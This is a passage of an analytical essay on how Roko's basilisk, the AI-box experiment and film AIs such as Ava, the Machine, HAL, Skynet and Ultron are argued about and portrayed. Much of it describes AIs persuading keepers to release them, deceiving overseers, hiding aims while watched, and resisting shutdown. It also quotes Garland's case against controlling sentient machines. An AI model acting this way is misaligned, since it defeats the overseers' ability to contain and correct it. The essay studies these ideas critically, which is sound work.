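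Bob does best if Alice believes his threat and he then doesn't carry it out. Alice could rule this out only if she knew in great detail how Bob reasons. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on earth, including himself, had the knowledge to be blackmailed in this way even if they wanted to be.

Another objection comes from the debate over Pascal's wager. The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that we should live as believers because we give up little and the possible reward or punishment is infinite. Critics replied that a different god might punish people for believing out of calculation. Similarly, we can imagine an AI that tortures everyone who helped to build Roko's AI. If both AIs seem equally likely, the two threats cancel and Alice has only lost her 10. Roko himself accepted this objection in 2020.

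At least one person has feared the basilisk's threat with its demand reversed. Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a fringe group called the Zizians, wrote that she came to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. Someone who feared both threats equally could not obey both demands.

The remaining premises are doubtful too. The argument requires Alice to regard the suffering of a simulated copy as her own, and the AI to reconstruct her from records that mostly no longer exist. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross added that if the AI improves itself through many generations, people today are only its remote ancestors, and he compared blaming them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having children. Yudkowsky also denied that an AI with good values would torture anybody, since torture is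 contrary to those values.

*Roko's Basilisk may work on humans*, a dissenting forum post, concedes that Roko's benevolent AI is unlikely and replaces it with an AI whose goal depends on its own existence. This avoids having to explain why a benevolent AI would torture people, but it worsens the problem the argument shares with Pascal's wager, because such an AI could have countless goals and people trying to build a good AI have no reason to pick any of them.

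### The ban and the frightened readers

Yudkowsky replied to the post, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot", and within four hours he had deleted it and its comments. Singler (2016), in *dont read this post*, quotes the notice Yudkowsky left behind, in which he said the post had done "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". His ban on the subject lasted until October 2015.

In his explanations on Reddit, Yudkowsky called his shouting foolish and said he had never thought Roko was right. He feared that somebody might repair the argument, and he saw no benefit to readers that could justify the risk. He was treating it as an information hazard, knowledge that harms the people who have it. David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT" had already used the word "basilisk" for an image that destroys the minds of people who see it, and a commenter on Roko's post noticed the likeness. But Yudkowsky's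 first reply had warned that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive to do "extremely evil things", so a reader in 2010 could fairly have concluded that he took the danger seriously.

Outsiders did conclude this, and many assumed that LessWrong's members believed the argument. Members couldn't correct them on their own forum, and the deletions had also removed refutations of the argument. For several years RationalWiki was the main place to read about the affair, and its editors received emails from distressed LessWrong readers who had nowhere else to ask for help.

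Reports of panic grew as people repeated them. Roko had mentioned one person at the Singularity Institute who had terrible nightmares. A press article later repeated a rumour that a reader had suffered a nervous breakdown, and an online encyclopedia then credited Yudkowsky with saying that several readers had. Gwern Branwen, a long-standing forum member, replied that only a few members seemed to take the idea very seriously, and that people who described the victims in detail had never met any.

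The basilisk had some victims, including Roko, who wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. The best figures come from a 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider community. Asked whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk, 8.8 per cent of about 1,600 people said yes, another 11.8 per cent said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 79.4 per cent said no. Asked for the longest time they had spent worrying, about four in five said a minute or less, and eight people said more than a month. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not represent the whole community. The results suggest that a small number of people were in real distress but that there was no general panic.

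### Press versions and a television joke

In 2014, Slate published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach explained that the basilisk threatened only people who accepted a set of unusual premises, which the headline left out. Other writers presented Roko as telling people to donate or suffer, which turned his objection to a particular AI design into an appeal to support it. By 2020, according to the blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, the basilisk was basically a meme for mocking LessWrong or technology enthusiasts in general.

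The Conversation, a news site for articles by academics, retold the case in 2018. In its summary, we guarantee our own obsolescence if we help create the AI, and it "might punish us for eternity" if we don't. The punishment now threatens everybody, including people who have never heard of the AI, and the summary leaves out the lives the AI could have saved. The article does discuss prediction through Newcomb's paradox, in which a near-perfect predictor has already put $1 million in a closed box if it foresaw that you would take only that box and leave another one holding $1,000. But the article then says that everything depends on whether you believe in the basilisk at all, which replaces prediction with faith. It also describes the basilisk as a wager on "a vengeful Almighty", and only later explains that the AI isn't deliberately vengeful and tortures people to deter resistance.

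Some later accounts keep much of the original argument. Felton (2025), in *Roko's Basilisk*, written for the popular science site IFLScience, quotes Roko's own passage and keeps the benevolent AI, the greater danger to people who know about it, and the objection that punishment would waste resources. But Felton also quotes the philosopher Isabel Millar on the "vengeful Abrahamic nature of the Basilisk" and ends with a joke about a vengeful basilisk. A vengeful AI would want people to suffer for what they did, whereas Roko's AI punishes only because people in the past could foresee the punishment. If nobody could foresee it, the AI would have no reason to hurt anyone.

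HBO's start-up comedy *Silicon Valley* also has a basilisk joke. In the fifth episode of the fifth season, the programmer Gilfoyle decides to work on an AI because, if its rise is inevitable, "our digital overlords will punish those of us who did not help them". The joke works because Gilfoyle sounds logical, but his reason is the familiar fear of displeasing the powerful. Roko's AI had a reason to care about help, since more people would die each day it was delayed. Gilfoyle assumes his overlords will arrive whether or not he helps, so the line gives them no motive for punishment except wounded pride.

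Other adaptations keep different parts of the thought experiment. In cards from the video game *Destiny*, researchers study a specimen that is simulating them and realise that they may be the simulations. In the *Doctor Who* episode "Extremis", a book drives its readers to suicide by revealing that they live in a simulation made by a would-be invader. Knowledge is still dangerous in this version, but no one is asking for help. Daniel Frost's novel *The God AI* adds a simulated heaven to the hell, whereas Roko's donors could hope only to be left alone. Andrew Hickey's *The Basilisk Murders* is a murder mystery about the community of people who worry about the basilisk, set at one of their conventions.

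*Roko's Wager*, a short story published in Sci Phi Journal in 2022, keeps the most important condition, that telling people about the danger spreads it. Its believers practise "a kind of reverse-evangelism" and must hide their news from everyone they meet. The AI is built because enough engineers heard the argument and believed it. This explains how the basilisk could come about better than most of the journalism does, because fear of the machine is what leads people to build it. The story does need its engineers to give in to the threat, which the critics advise against.

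### Grimes and the girl group

The Canadian musician Grimes created a character called Rococo Basilisk for the 2015 video of "Flesh Without Blood". The name is a pun on Roko and rococo, the ornate eighteenth-century style. Grimes described the character as "doomed to be eternally tortured by an artificial intelligence" and compared her to Marie Antoinette. The character keeps the thought experiment's punishment but not the reason for it, and a viewer who doesn't know LessWrong sees only an extravagant costume.

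In 2018 Elon Musk thought of the same pun, looked it up and found that Grimes had used it three years earlier. He got in touch, and the two appeared as a couple at the Met Gala that spring. Celebrity pages covered the story, and their readers needed to know only that the basilisk was a frightening AI.

"We Appreciate Power" followed later in 2018. Dazed's *Grimes is back with new single 'We Appreciate Power'* reports that the song is from the point of view of a girl group that spreads propaganda for AI, inspired by North Korea's Moranbong Band. The press release promised that future AI overlords would see that listeners had supported their message, and would be less likely to delete the listeners' offspring. People could therefore make themselves safer just by playing the song, whereas hearing the message put Roko's readers in danger, and safety would have cost them all their disposable income.

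| Version | What does it want, and how did it come to want it? | Why does it harm people? | Why can nobody stop it? | What would have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roko's post, 2010 | What humanity would want on reflection, because its makers chose that goal | The prospect of punishment brings in money and speeds up its creation | It works through predictions that people make before it exists | A design that rules out such threats |
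| The Conversation, 2018 | To improve; it became self-aware and all-powerful | Torture deters people from resisting it | It is all-powerful | Helping it, at the price of our own obsolescence |
| *Silicon Valley*, 2018 | Power; origin left open | They did not help it | Its rise is inevitable | Helping it in time |
| "We Appreciate Power", 2018 | Public support; origin left open | They did not support its message | The singers take its rule for granted | Listening to the song |

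Roko's remedy was work for engineers, who should choose a different goal. In the later versions, people can only try to please the machine.

Grimes has a good defence against the charge of spoiling the argument. The singers are characters, modelled on a band that performs for a dictatorship, and the press release's promise that streaming the song will protect listeners' children is deliberately absurd. Anyone who laughs at that promise has seen through the threat, which is close to what the critics recommend. Interview Magazine's *This Is A Bigger Deal Than Jesus* reports that Grimes herself finds the overlords weird.

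The defence has limits, because someone who hears the song without the press release has to spot the satire unaided. The satire is also about people who grovel to power, so a listener can get the joke and still assume that overlords are coming and will remember who was loyal. The song leaves out the reasons, given on the forum, for doubting that an AI would punish anyone. This is a fair choice for a pop song, but even a listener who takes it as intended learns nothing about Roko's argument.

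### Implicit religion

The anthropologist Beth Singler has asked why a forum of committed atheists produced something so close to a sermon on hell. Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* treats the case as implicit religion, in which commitments people regard as secular take a religious form. Singler leaves aside whether the argument is valid and looks at its likeness to older religious arguments, at members' expectation that the singularity would be a being with intentions, and at how the community talked about itself. LessWrong's members contrasted their own rationality with religion and made fun of believers, while circulating a story about a future judge who knows what everyone did. Singler reads the dismissals of the basilisk partly as boundary work, by which members separated themselves from religion. Last Word on Nothing's *Redux* quotes the same view of an "explicitly secular community"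 taking up religious ideas.

The religious reading explains much about the popular versions. Audiences already know the story of a god who rewards the faithful and damns the rest, so a writer short of space can borrow it. RationalWiki's editors advise readers to replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade", the term for bargaining without contact, with "prayer". The substitution makes the argument easier to follow, but it also makes it easier to overlook that Roko's AI, unlike Pascal's God, would exist only if people built it, and that Roko was asking them not to build that one.

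The religious reading fits the forum less well. Most members rejected the argument, giving reasons that would apply to any blackmailer. A threat can resemble damnation without anyone worshipping the being that makes it. Singler's case is strongest for the people who lost sleep over the basilisk even though they thought it was silly, since a calculation alone would not have kept them awake.

Grimes has since said openly what Singler found implicit. In an April 2026 interview reported in Consequence's *Grimes Calls AI "Bigger Than Jesus"*, she compared the arrival of AI with monotheism taking over the Western world and called it the most dangerous thing that is ever going to happen. Unlike the basilisk, the AI in her recent songs doesn't offer to spare people who help it. Ragusa (2025), in *Grimes Reveals New Song "Artificial Angels" Written from the Perspective of AI*, quotes the song's opening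 boast about being "hunted by something smarter than you", and VICE's *Grimes drops new single from the perspective of AI* quotes the line "Power isn't given, it is taken". The AI speaks as a hunter telling its prey how being hunted feels, which is a clear case of villain framing.

*Psy Opera*, the album she announced that spring, is more divided. Stereogum's *Grimes Releases "Accelerando"* (2026) describes it as a concept album about AI causing human extinction, and says it also grew out of her belief that people compare better with machines than AI's admirers claim. Grimes objected to people saying "We're building gods" because it lets them forget that they are responsible for what they make. Her objection is close to Roko's original point that the designers still have a choice.

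Grimes released two more songs, "Killing God With Computers" and "Deepseek", on 20 November 2026. Teco Apple's *Grimes lança as faixas "KILLING GOD WITH COMPUTERS" e "DEEPSEEK"* (2026) gives the album's release date as 22 January, but Stereogum's *Grimes Shares AI-Assisted Song* (2026) found no official date that same day. Some of the lyrics to "Deepseek" came from the Chinese chatbot of that name. The song opens "If I were alive, I'd resent you", and in the chorus the machine promises to eat the listener's world. The lyrics are poor evidence of what a chatbot would want, since Grimes chose the subject and decided which lines to keep. They give the machine a grudge, which Roko's AI never had, although the first line makes that grudge depend on the machine being alive.

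Grimes also told an interviewer she hoped that if people went extinct, an AI on good terms with us would keep our DNA and make more of us when conditions improved. In Roko's post, the AI brings back the dead to punish them for donating too little.

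## The boxed AI: from typed conversation to film character

The boxed AI can only type messages to its keepers, but a keeper who reads them can open the box. A superintelligence would be better than people at changing minds, and stronger locks don't help if it can persuade whoever holds the key. If the keepers refused to read its messages, they would gain nothing from having built it.

An AI could have reason to leave its box even without resenting it, because it can probably do more for almost any goal outside. Bostrom raised the problem in 2003 and turned to the AI's goals in the next paragraph, instead of looking for a better box. The argument allows for a box as an extra precaution, but not as the whole safety plan.

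### Two games in 2002

Yudkowsky had often heard people say that they would refuse to let the AI out, whatever it typed. He offered to test them in a role-play, with himself as the AI and the sceptic as the gatekeeper, in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not let him out by the end, Yudkowsky would pay a small sum. He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 in July, and both let him out. The players agreed to reveal nothing except the outcome, so nobody else has read what they typed.

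After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote rules for future games. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words. The gatekeeper may refuse to release the AI for a bad reason or for none, but has to keep talking. Other rules favour the AI. The gatekeeper decides alone, with no colleagues to consult, and the AI player makes up the results of any test the gatekeeper runs within the story, even an inspection of the AI's code.

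A year later, Bostrom cited the games as "preliminary experimental evidence" that a boxed superintelligence could talk its way out. On his own page, Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is the better description. Even if gatekeepers gave in only half the time, he would win two games in a row a quarter of the time. Yudkowsky later played three more games after people offered him thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped. He played the AI in all five games, and the gatekeepers were volunteers.

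Yudkowsky insisted on secrecy so that nobody could read a transcript and say they would never have fallen for that. That is a good reason, but secrecy also means outsiders can't tell whether a gatekeeper met an argument that would move a real guard or gave in because only $10 was at stake. One reader, Hal Finney, suggested publishing an interview with each gatekeeper beforehand to show how firmly that person had decided. A real guard might believe that a mistake could kill everyone, and so have a much stronger reason to keep refusing. But a real superintelligence would be cleverer than Yudkowsky and might have years instead of hours, so his two losses don't show that a real guard would hold out. The games do show that people who are certain no typed message could change their minds can be wrong, but the case against relying on a box doesn't depend on the games.

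### Ava and her keeper

Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014) has nearly the same plot as the game. Caleb, a young programmer at a search company, wins a week at the remote home of its founder, Nathan, who has built a robot called Ava. Nathan asks Caleb to interview her through a glass wall and decide whether she is conscious. Ava warns Caleb not to trust Nathan, and Caleb falls for her and reprograms the security system so that the doors will open. Near the end, Nathan admits that the interviews were a cover. He had picked Caleb as a decent man with no family and no girlfriend, and wanted to see whether Ava could use him to get out. Ava then kills Nathan, leaves Caleb locked inside and flies out by helicopter.

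In Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots*, Garland recalls a friend who believed that no machine could be sentient. Garland disliked this view, read opposing arguments and found a book by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, which helped him come up with the idea for the film. Shanahan became its scientific adviser, although he says in Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017) that the script was about 95 per cent finished when he first saw it and that he corrected only a few phrases.

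Another objection to the script had a larger effect. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person or machine and tries to tell which it is. One of the people who checked the script pointed out that Caleb can see Ava, so he isn't running a Turing test. Garland then wrote a speech in which Nathan explains that Ava would pass that test, and that he wants to know whether Caleb will still feel she is conscious when he can see that she is a robot.

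Ex Machina replaces the text channel with speech, which weakens the argument. In the thought experiment, the boxed AI can only type, because the claim is that words alone are enough to persuade someone to release it. Ava has a face and a voice, and Shanahan says that Caleb's attraction to her drives much of the plot. A viewer could reasonably conclude that Nathan would have survived if he had used a text-only interface or chosen a happily married judge. Yudkowsky kept his conversations secret to prevent this kind of reassurance. A film has to show the conversation, and by making Caleb lonely, Garland gives viewers who aren't lonely a reason to feel safe.

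Ava wants freedom for its own sake, whereas the boxed AI in the thought experiment needs to get out only to achieve some other goal. She has reason to hurry because Nathan plans to wipe her memory when he builds the next model. She tells Caleb she would like to stand at a busy city crossing and watch people, and in the last scene she is in a city crowd.

Ava may be a manipulative optimizer who used Caleb's pity to escape. She abandons him as soon as the doors open, and he is the last person alive who could tell the world what she is. On this reading, she needs only a goal and an understanding of the obstacles, not malice. Or she may be a captive with a just complaint who sees two men on the other side of the glass and deceives Caleb to escape from Nathan.

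Garland told Popular Science that he felt closest to the machine, Ava, and that her actions seem much more reasonable if we see her as "a woman in a glass box". According to WYPR's *More Fear of Human Intelligence Than Artificial Intelligence in Ex Machina* (2015), he used the sound design to give her a "slightly nursery" quality to suggest innocence. He made Nathan a technology magnate because he couldn't imagine such a person coming from anywhere else, and he thinks that anything that powerful needs watching even when it is doing no harm. When Robinson (2015), in *Alex Garland is fine with not having answers for Ex Machina’s questions*, called the film a horror film, he replied that "the horror is with people".

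Two editing decisions show how easily the film could have made Ava seem less human. In the script, a scene at the helicopter showed the world as Ava sees it, in waveforms and facial recognition data, which the audience would find "utterly alien". Garland's team tried the scene in a rough cut and removed it. Garland kept a shot of Ava smiling to herself on the stairs, although Shanahan had told him the smile was too human. Garland wanted it to seem human. In an interview quoted by Bleeding Cool, he reasons that she must be conscious because nobody is there to fool.

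The smile doesn't settle whether Ava was manipulating Caleb, because a conscious person can still manipulate people. She may have suffered behind the glass and never cared about him. Her complaint against Nathan is easy to accept, but it doesn't explain why she abandons the man who let her out. Garland defends her by saying that she sees both men as captors, which explains her choice but doesn't justify it.

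The thought experiment allows the AI's distress to be read only as manipulation, partly because of how Yudkowsky set it up. He played the AI himself and could close the chat window whenever he liked, so anything he typed about the misery of confinement was a move in the game. His rules also stated that the gatekeeper has no way of knowing whether the AI is honest. The argument is made from the gatekeeper's side, where a mistake could be fatal and the AI's feelings don't reduce the risk. Garland filmed from both sides of the glass, and a viewer who sees Ava frightened starts to consider how confinement harms her.

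Reviewers in 2015 often paired the film with *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, whose robot openly hates its maker. GeekWire's reviewer described the ambitions of such machines as human foibles projected onto inventions. That criticism applies better to Ultron's hatred than to an escape, since a machine with almost any goal could have a reason to leave its box.

### Five seasons of argument

The CBS crime series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) dealt with AI confinement throughout its five seasons. Its creator, Jonathan Nolan, sought out AI researchers, and the third-season DVD includes a discussion between him and Steve Omohundro. Bostrom had built on Omohundro's work on the basic "drives" of AI systems. In the series, a reclusive programmer named Harold Finch builds the Machine to find terrorists in the US government's surveillance data. In Gizmodo's *What makes the Machine on Person of Interest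 a science fiction rarity*, Nolan describes Finch's solution as building an AI that can detect criminal intent and then locking it "completely away". The Machine sends out only the nine-digit Social Security numbers of people who are about to be involved in violence, which leaves it much less room for persuasion than Yudkowsky had in his chat.

The box still fails to contain the Machine. In "Zero Day", the second-to-last episode of the second season, Finch admits that he programmed the Machine to erase its memories every night because he was alarmed that it had begun to develop feelings for him. The Machine has been paying office workers to type the memories back in each day, and none of them knows what the job is for. "You killed it every night," says Root, a hacker who believes that the Machine is alive. Gizmodo's *On Person of Interest, we confront the tragedy of AI life* sides with her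 and refers to Finch's "crimes".

Once the Machine is free, the characters argue about its values. In the third season they come to believe that it wants them to kill a congressman who is helping to bring a rival AI, Samaritan, into service. They refuse, and in the season finale Root points out that dozens of innocent people have died as a result. An AI that cares about saving lives may still ask for something its friends think is murder, and the writers don't settle whether the team was right to refuse.

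"Prophets", an October 2014 episode, goes back to 2001 and shows why Finch was afraid. One early version of the Machine lies to him, another tries to get out through his business partner's laptop, and a third tries to kill him. According to Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest* (2014), the Machine was the only one of 43 versions that did none of these things. Finch concludes that he must control it "or one day it will control us". Root tells him that he is the difference between the Machine and Samaritan.

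The one success supports Root, while the 42 failures before it support Finch. But Finch kept the version that behaved well while he was watching, and a version better at hiding its aims would have passed the same inspection. Developers who choose a system by its visible behaviour likewise risk choosing one with inner misalignment. A commenter on the review asked whether the Machine would turn evil when Finch died. By Bostrom's reasoning about friendship, it would stay kind if it cares about people for their own sake, but there is less reason for optimism if it is only obeying Finch.

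By the fifth season Finch has another reason to loosen the restraints. In The A.V. Club's *The exec producers of Person Of Interest suspect Facebook*, the producer Greg Plageman explains that Finch put a limiter on the Machine because he never trusted people to control something more intelligent than themselves. Root wants it off because they are losing to Samaritan, a rival AI that never had such limits. The role-plays left out this pressure. A keeper who fears someone else's AI may loosen the restraints even if his own AI makes no clever argument.

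| Version | What does it want, and how did it come to want it? | Why does it harm people? | Why can nobody stop it? | What would have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boxed AI, 2002–2003 | Left open; almost any goal gives it a reason to leave | Left open; it would be free to pursue a goal that may not include people | It persuades a keeper to release it | A goal that makes its release safe |
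| *Ex Machina*, 2014 | Freedom; it learned about people from a search company's data | Nathan is its jailer, and Caleb knows what it is | Caleb, lonely and in love, opens the doors | For Garland, treating it as a person |
| The Machine, *Person of Interest* | To save people, as Finch taught it | It rarely does, though earlier versions lied and attacked | People help it, for pay or out of faith | Either Finch's restraints or his upbringing of it |
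| Samaritan, *Person of Interest* | Control over society | People get in the way of its plans | It rigs elections, and its followers obey it | A maker like Finch, in Root's view |

In each of these stories, people are the weak point of the box. Garland and Nolan also made audiences care about the machine inside. Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025) describes how the Machine goes from sinister to heroic, and in the last episode one of the main characters gives his life to save it.

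Sympathy for a boxed AI makes its keeper's job harder. Garland told Scientific American that people shouldn't try to control sentient machines, because such machines would have rights. He had been reading a 2015 open letter in which, as he understood it, leading AI scientists promised to make AI systems do what people want. He agreed only "provided they're not self-aware". The boxed-AI argument doesn't allow for this condition, but it is reasonable. If Ava can suffer, keeping her behind glass wrongs her, even if releasing her is dangerous. A keeper can't find out by asking, because an AI that feels nothing also has a reason to claim it suffers if getting out would serve its goal. The keeper would need other evidence, such as knowledge of how the AI works inside.

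## How an indifferent machine becomes a villain

Garland made Ava easier to pity by letting her smile on the stairs, and the same kind of human touch can make a machine easier to hate. The paperclip maximizer is hard to film because it has no face, nothing to say to anyone and no wish to win. Its makers are a team with a faulty specification, and people die because they are in the way. Turning the machine into a villain solves all these problems for a screenwriter, but each fix damages a different part of the thought experiment's argument.

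The machine's motive usually changes first. Actors can play hatred, fear and wounded pride, and audiences understand these feelings without explanation. A hero can also taunt a proud machine into a mistake, which would never work on a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The new motive leaves out the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal. Viewers who learn that dangerous machines hate us have a reason to worry less about any machine that doesn't.

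The hero also needs somebody to confront. A real AI might run on thousands of computers and never explain itself, but on screen it gets a voice, a red eye or a metal body. Even then, audiences seem to look for a person behind the machine. In The A.V. Club's coverage of *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, Tom Hiddleston recalls that his character Loki, the villain of an earlier film, was going to appear in one scene, but the studio cut him because test audiences decided that Loki must be controlling the robot Ultron. Giving the machine a body makes the story clearer, but it also makes the machine seem much easier to stop, because the hero can attack it in one place.

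Few viewers would enjoy watching programmers overlook a flaw in a goal system. A genius who ignores a warning makes a much better character, so films turn the technical error into one person's arrogance, which gives the audience somebody to blame and perhaps to forgive. The lesson becomes that AI is safe if modest people build it. But the programmers in Bostrom's thought experiment meant well, and nothing in his paper suggests that they were arrogant.

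Killing people also becomes the machine's purpose. Suspense depends on a plan that the hero can discover and foil, such as "kill everyone" rather than "make more paperclips." But viewers may then ask why a machine would bother, and dismiss the whole danger when they can't think of an answer. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, explains indifference through the way people treat other species. We keep pigs in cramped cages because we like bacon, without any desire to enslave them, and hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without trying to.

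Few films make all these changes completely. The best-known machine villains differ in how much of the original reasoning their scripts keep.

### HAL 9000

HAL 9000 runs the spaceship Discovery One in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Jolly recounts in *Bad Machines* that HAL predicts an antenna part will fail, but the astronauts fetch it and find nothing wrong. Ground control tells them HAL is mistaken, and HAL blames human error. Two astronauts shut themselves in a pod where he can't hear them and discuss turning him off, but he reads their lips. He then kills everyone on board except Dave Bowman, who disconnects him.

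Nobody in the film explains the false report, but there are clues. Just before HAL announces the fault, he asks Bowman about odd rumours surrounding the mission. After the disconnection, a recorded message reveals that HAL was the only one on board who had known the mission's real purpose. HAL says he locked Bowman out because the mission is too important to let Bowman jeopardize it. This is ordinary instrumental reasoning, since a disconnected computer can't complete a mission. But HAL also says "I'm afraid" as Bowman removes his memory, and a viewer can't tell whether he means it or is trying to manipulate Bowman one last time.

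A draft script for Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* makes HAL's behaviour clearer than the finished film does. According to Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick*, the draft has a second HAL that explains what the first is doing and tells Bowman that the first has become "dangerously unreliable". The film leaves this out.

Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the script with Kubrick, explained HAL's behavior in his novel of the same year. HAL's makers built him to report information accurately, but officials ordered him to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. The conflict causes his errors, and he panics at the threat of disconnection because he has never slept and doesn't know that one can wake up again. The sequel film, *2010* (1984), gives the same cause. In dialogue quoted in the online film essay *2001: A Space Odyssey (1968)*, HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, complains that "HAL was told to lie by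 people who find it easy to lie" and says this made him paranoid.

Chandra calls HAL paranoid, as if diagnosing a patient, but an engineer could describe the same fault as two instructions that no one system could carry out together. That is a real design error that engineers can practically look for, and it means HAL needs no ill will to be dangerous. The American Film Institute nevertheless ranks him thirteenth among cinema's greatest villains, according to ACMI's *I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that*.

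### Skynet

Skynet, the military AI of the *Terminator* series, neither speaks nor appears in the first two films, and only got a human face in *Terminator Salvation* (2009). Viewers learn why it attacks humanity from two short speeches, which the journalist Matthew Yglesias quotes in *The case for Terminator analogies* on Slow Boring. In the 1984 film, a soldier from the future says that the defence computers "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". The speech in *Terminator 2* (1991) is more detailed. The United States puts Skynet in charge of strategic defence, and it learns at an accelerating rate. When it becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet fires its missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in America.

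This second version keeps much of the argument for instrumental convergence, since Skynet doesn't need to hate anyone to resist being switched off. But neither speech states Skynet's goal. Yglesias sensibly guesses that the military told it to eliminate threats and that it came to count everybody as a threat, including the Americans it was meant to defend. The films don't show whether somebody worded the order carelessly (outer misalignment) or learning produced some other goal (inner misalignment), so viewers can't learn the difference from them.

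Other scenes encourage viewers to think that the machines hate people. The soldier in the first film describes camps for "orderly disposal" of survivors and shows the number that a laser burned into his arm. Viewers who have seen pictures of Nazi death camps will likely assume that the same kind of hatred is behind these. Yet he also says that the Terminator, the killer android Skynet has sent, feels no pity, remorse or fear. The same character therefore describes both an indifferent machine and what sounds like genocide.

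### Ultron

In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), Tony Stark wants a defence system that will keep the peace so that his team of superheroes can retire, an order that could have come from a genie story. According to Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, he and Bruce Banner secretly build the system, Ultron, around an AI that they find inside a captured sceptre. Ultron decides as soon as he wakes that the only way to save Earth is to eradicate humanity, according to the Marvel Cinematic Universe Wiki's *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. In his first speech to the Avengers, however, he calls only for their extinction as the path to peace.

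The film soon gives Ultron reasons for killing beyond a misreading of the word "peace". That misreading alone would have made him a good illustration of outer misalignment, because a world without people has no wars. But he also says that the human race "had every opportunity to improve" and compares the coming disaster to Noah's flood, so the killing becomes a punishment. Shmoop's *Avengers: Age of Ultron* reproduces dialogue in which an arms dealer remarks that Ultron must be one of Stark's creations. Ultron shouts that "Stark is nothing!" and cuts off the man's arm. The injury does nothing for peace, and Ultron behaves like a son who can't bear any comparison with his father.

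Stark shows his hubris when he tells Banner that he doesn't want to hear that "man was not meant to meddle". The film also makes it hard to say what technical mistake he made, because the mind was already in the sceptre and wakes before his work should have made that possible. An engineer could therefore learn little from Stark about how to avoid a similar failure in a real AI system.

Godwin (2015), in *Building Ultron*, an article for the Society for Neuroscience, prefers Ultron's origin in the comics, where he is an AI experiment that improves itself until it escapes control. Godwin also points out that the film's Ultron trades quips with his enemies and lives in bodies they can smash. A patient AI might instead spend several human lifetimes gently nudging people, without any final battle. For protection, Godwin suggests bringing AIs up well, as with Stark's earlier assistant JARVIS, who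 learned his ethics over many years. That assumes a machine will adopt its teacher's values, which may not happen.

### The Entity

*Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), which President Biden watched at Camp David, came closer to portraying a machine without a character. In dialogue quoted on MovieQuotesandMore, intelligence officials describe an AI called the Entity as a "godless, stateless, amoral enemy". Their director says it is everywhere and nowhere and "has no center". They admit they can't stop it, whatever its ultimate goal may be.

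But an action film can't rely on an enemy like that for long, so the Entity acts through Gabriel, a human killer whom the hero, Ethan Hunt, can chase and fight. Hunt's colleague Luther advises him to think like the machine, "Cold, logical, unemotional", and later explains its behaviour by saying "it's afraid". Luther may only mean that the Entity foresees Hunt destroying it and acts to prevent it, but most viewers will take him literally.

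The Entity's origin involves rivalry as well as arrogance. According to Looper's account of *Mission: Impossible 7*, the US government made the Entity and tested it on a Russian submarine, where it developed a mind of its own and sank the vessel. Governments respond by trying to capture it, and Hunt is almost alone in wanting to destroy it. The film raises a problem that deserves serious attention, which is that governments won't give up a danger that is also a weapon. It weakens the point by giving the director of national intelligence a private plot to rule the world with the Entity's help.

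In *The Final Reckoning* (2025), the Entity takes over nuclear arsenals. According to SlashFilm's *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning Ending Explained*, it intends to wipe out humanity and sit out the war in an underground vault. This would be an odd way for a machine to protect itself. The war would destroy the networks it runs on and the people who maintain them, and leave it in a single shelter where its enemies would know to look. A plan this damaging to the Entity makes sense only if its goal is to kill people, and the film gives little reason for that goal.

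| Version | What does it want, and how did it come to want it? | Why does it harm people? | Why can nobody stop it? | What would have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL, 1968 film | To complete its mission, as its makers intended | The astronauts plan to disconnect it | It runs the ship, but Bowman does stop it | Left open |
| HAL, novel and sequel | To report accurately and also keep a secret, because officials ordered both | It breaks down under the conflict | As in the film | Letting it tell the crew the truth |
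| Skynet | Left open; it has charge of US defence | It sees people as a threat, or they try to shut it down | It controls the missiles | Keeping people in charge of them |
| Ultron | Peace, which Stark asked for | It blames people for the lack of peace, and resents Stark | It can move between many bodies | Stark heeding warnings |
| The Entity | Left open; it was a US weapon | Left open | It controls information, then missiles | Governments not building it |

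### The quarrel over *The Terminator*

Many people who work on AI risk dislike hearing it compared to *The Terminator*. AISafety.info objects that popular culture sees Skynet as malicious when it should be merely amoral, and that nobody is likely to use killer androids. The journalist Kelsey Piper told Yglesias on a 2021 podcast that films in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the subject by making it sound ridiculous. In a 2018 conversation with the writer Sam Harris, Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. Eden describes a more direct harm, in which some critics attacked film plots as if scientists had proposed them, and attributed those plots to authors who had rejected them.

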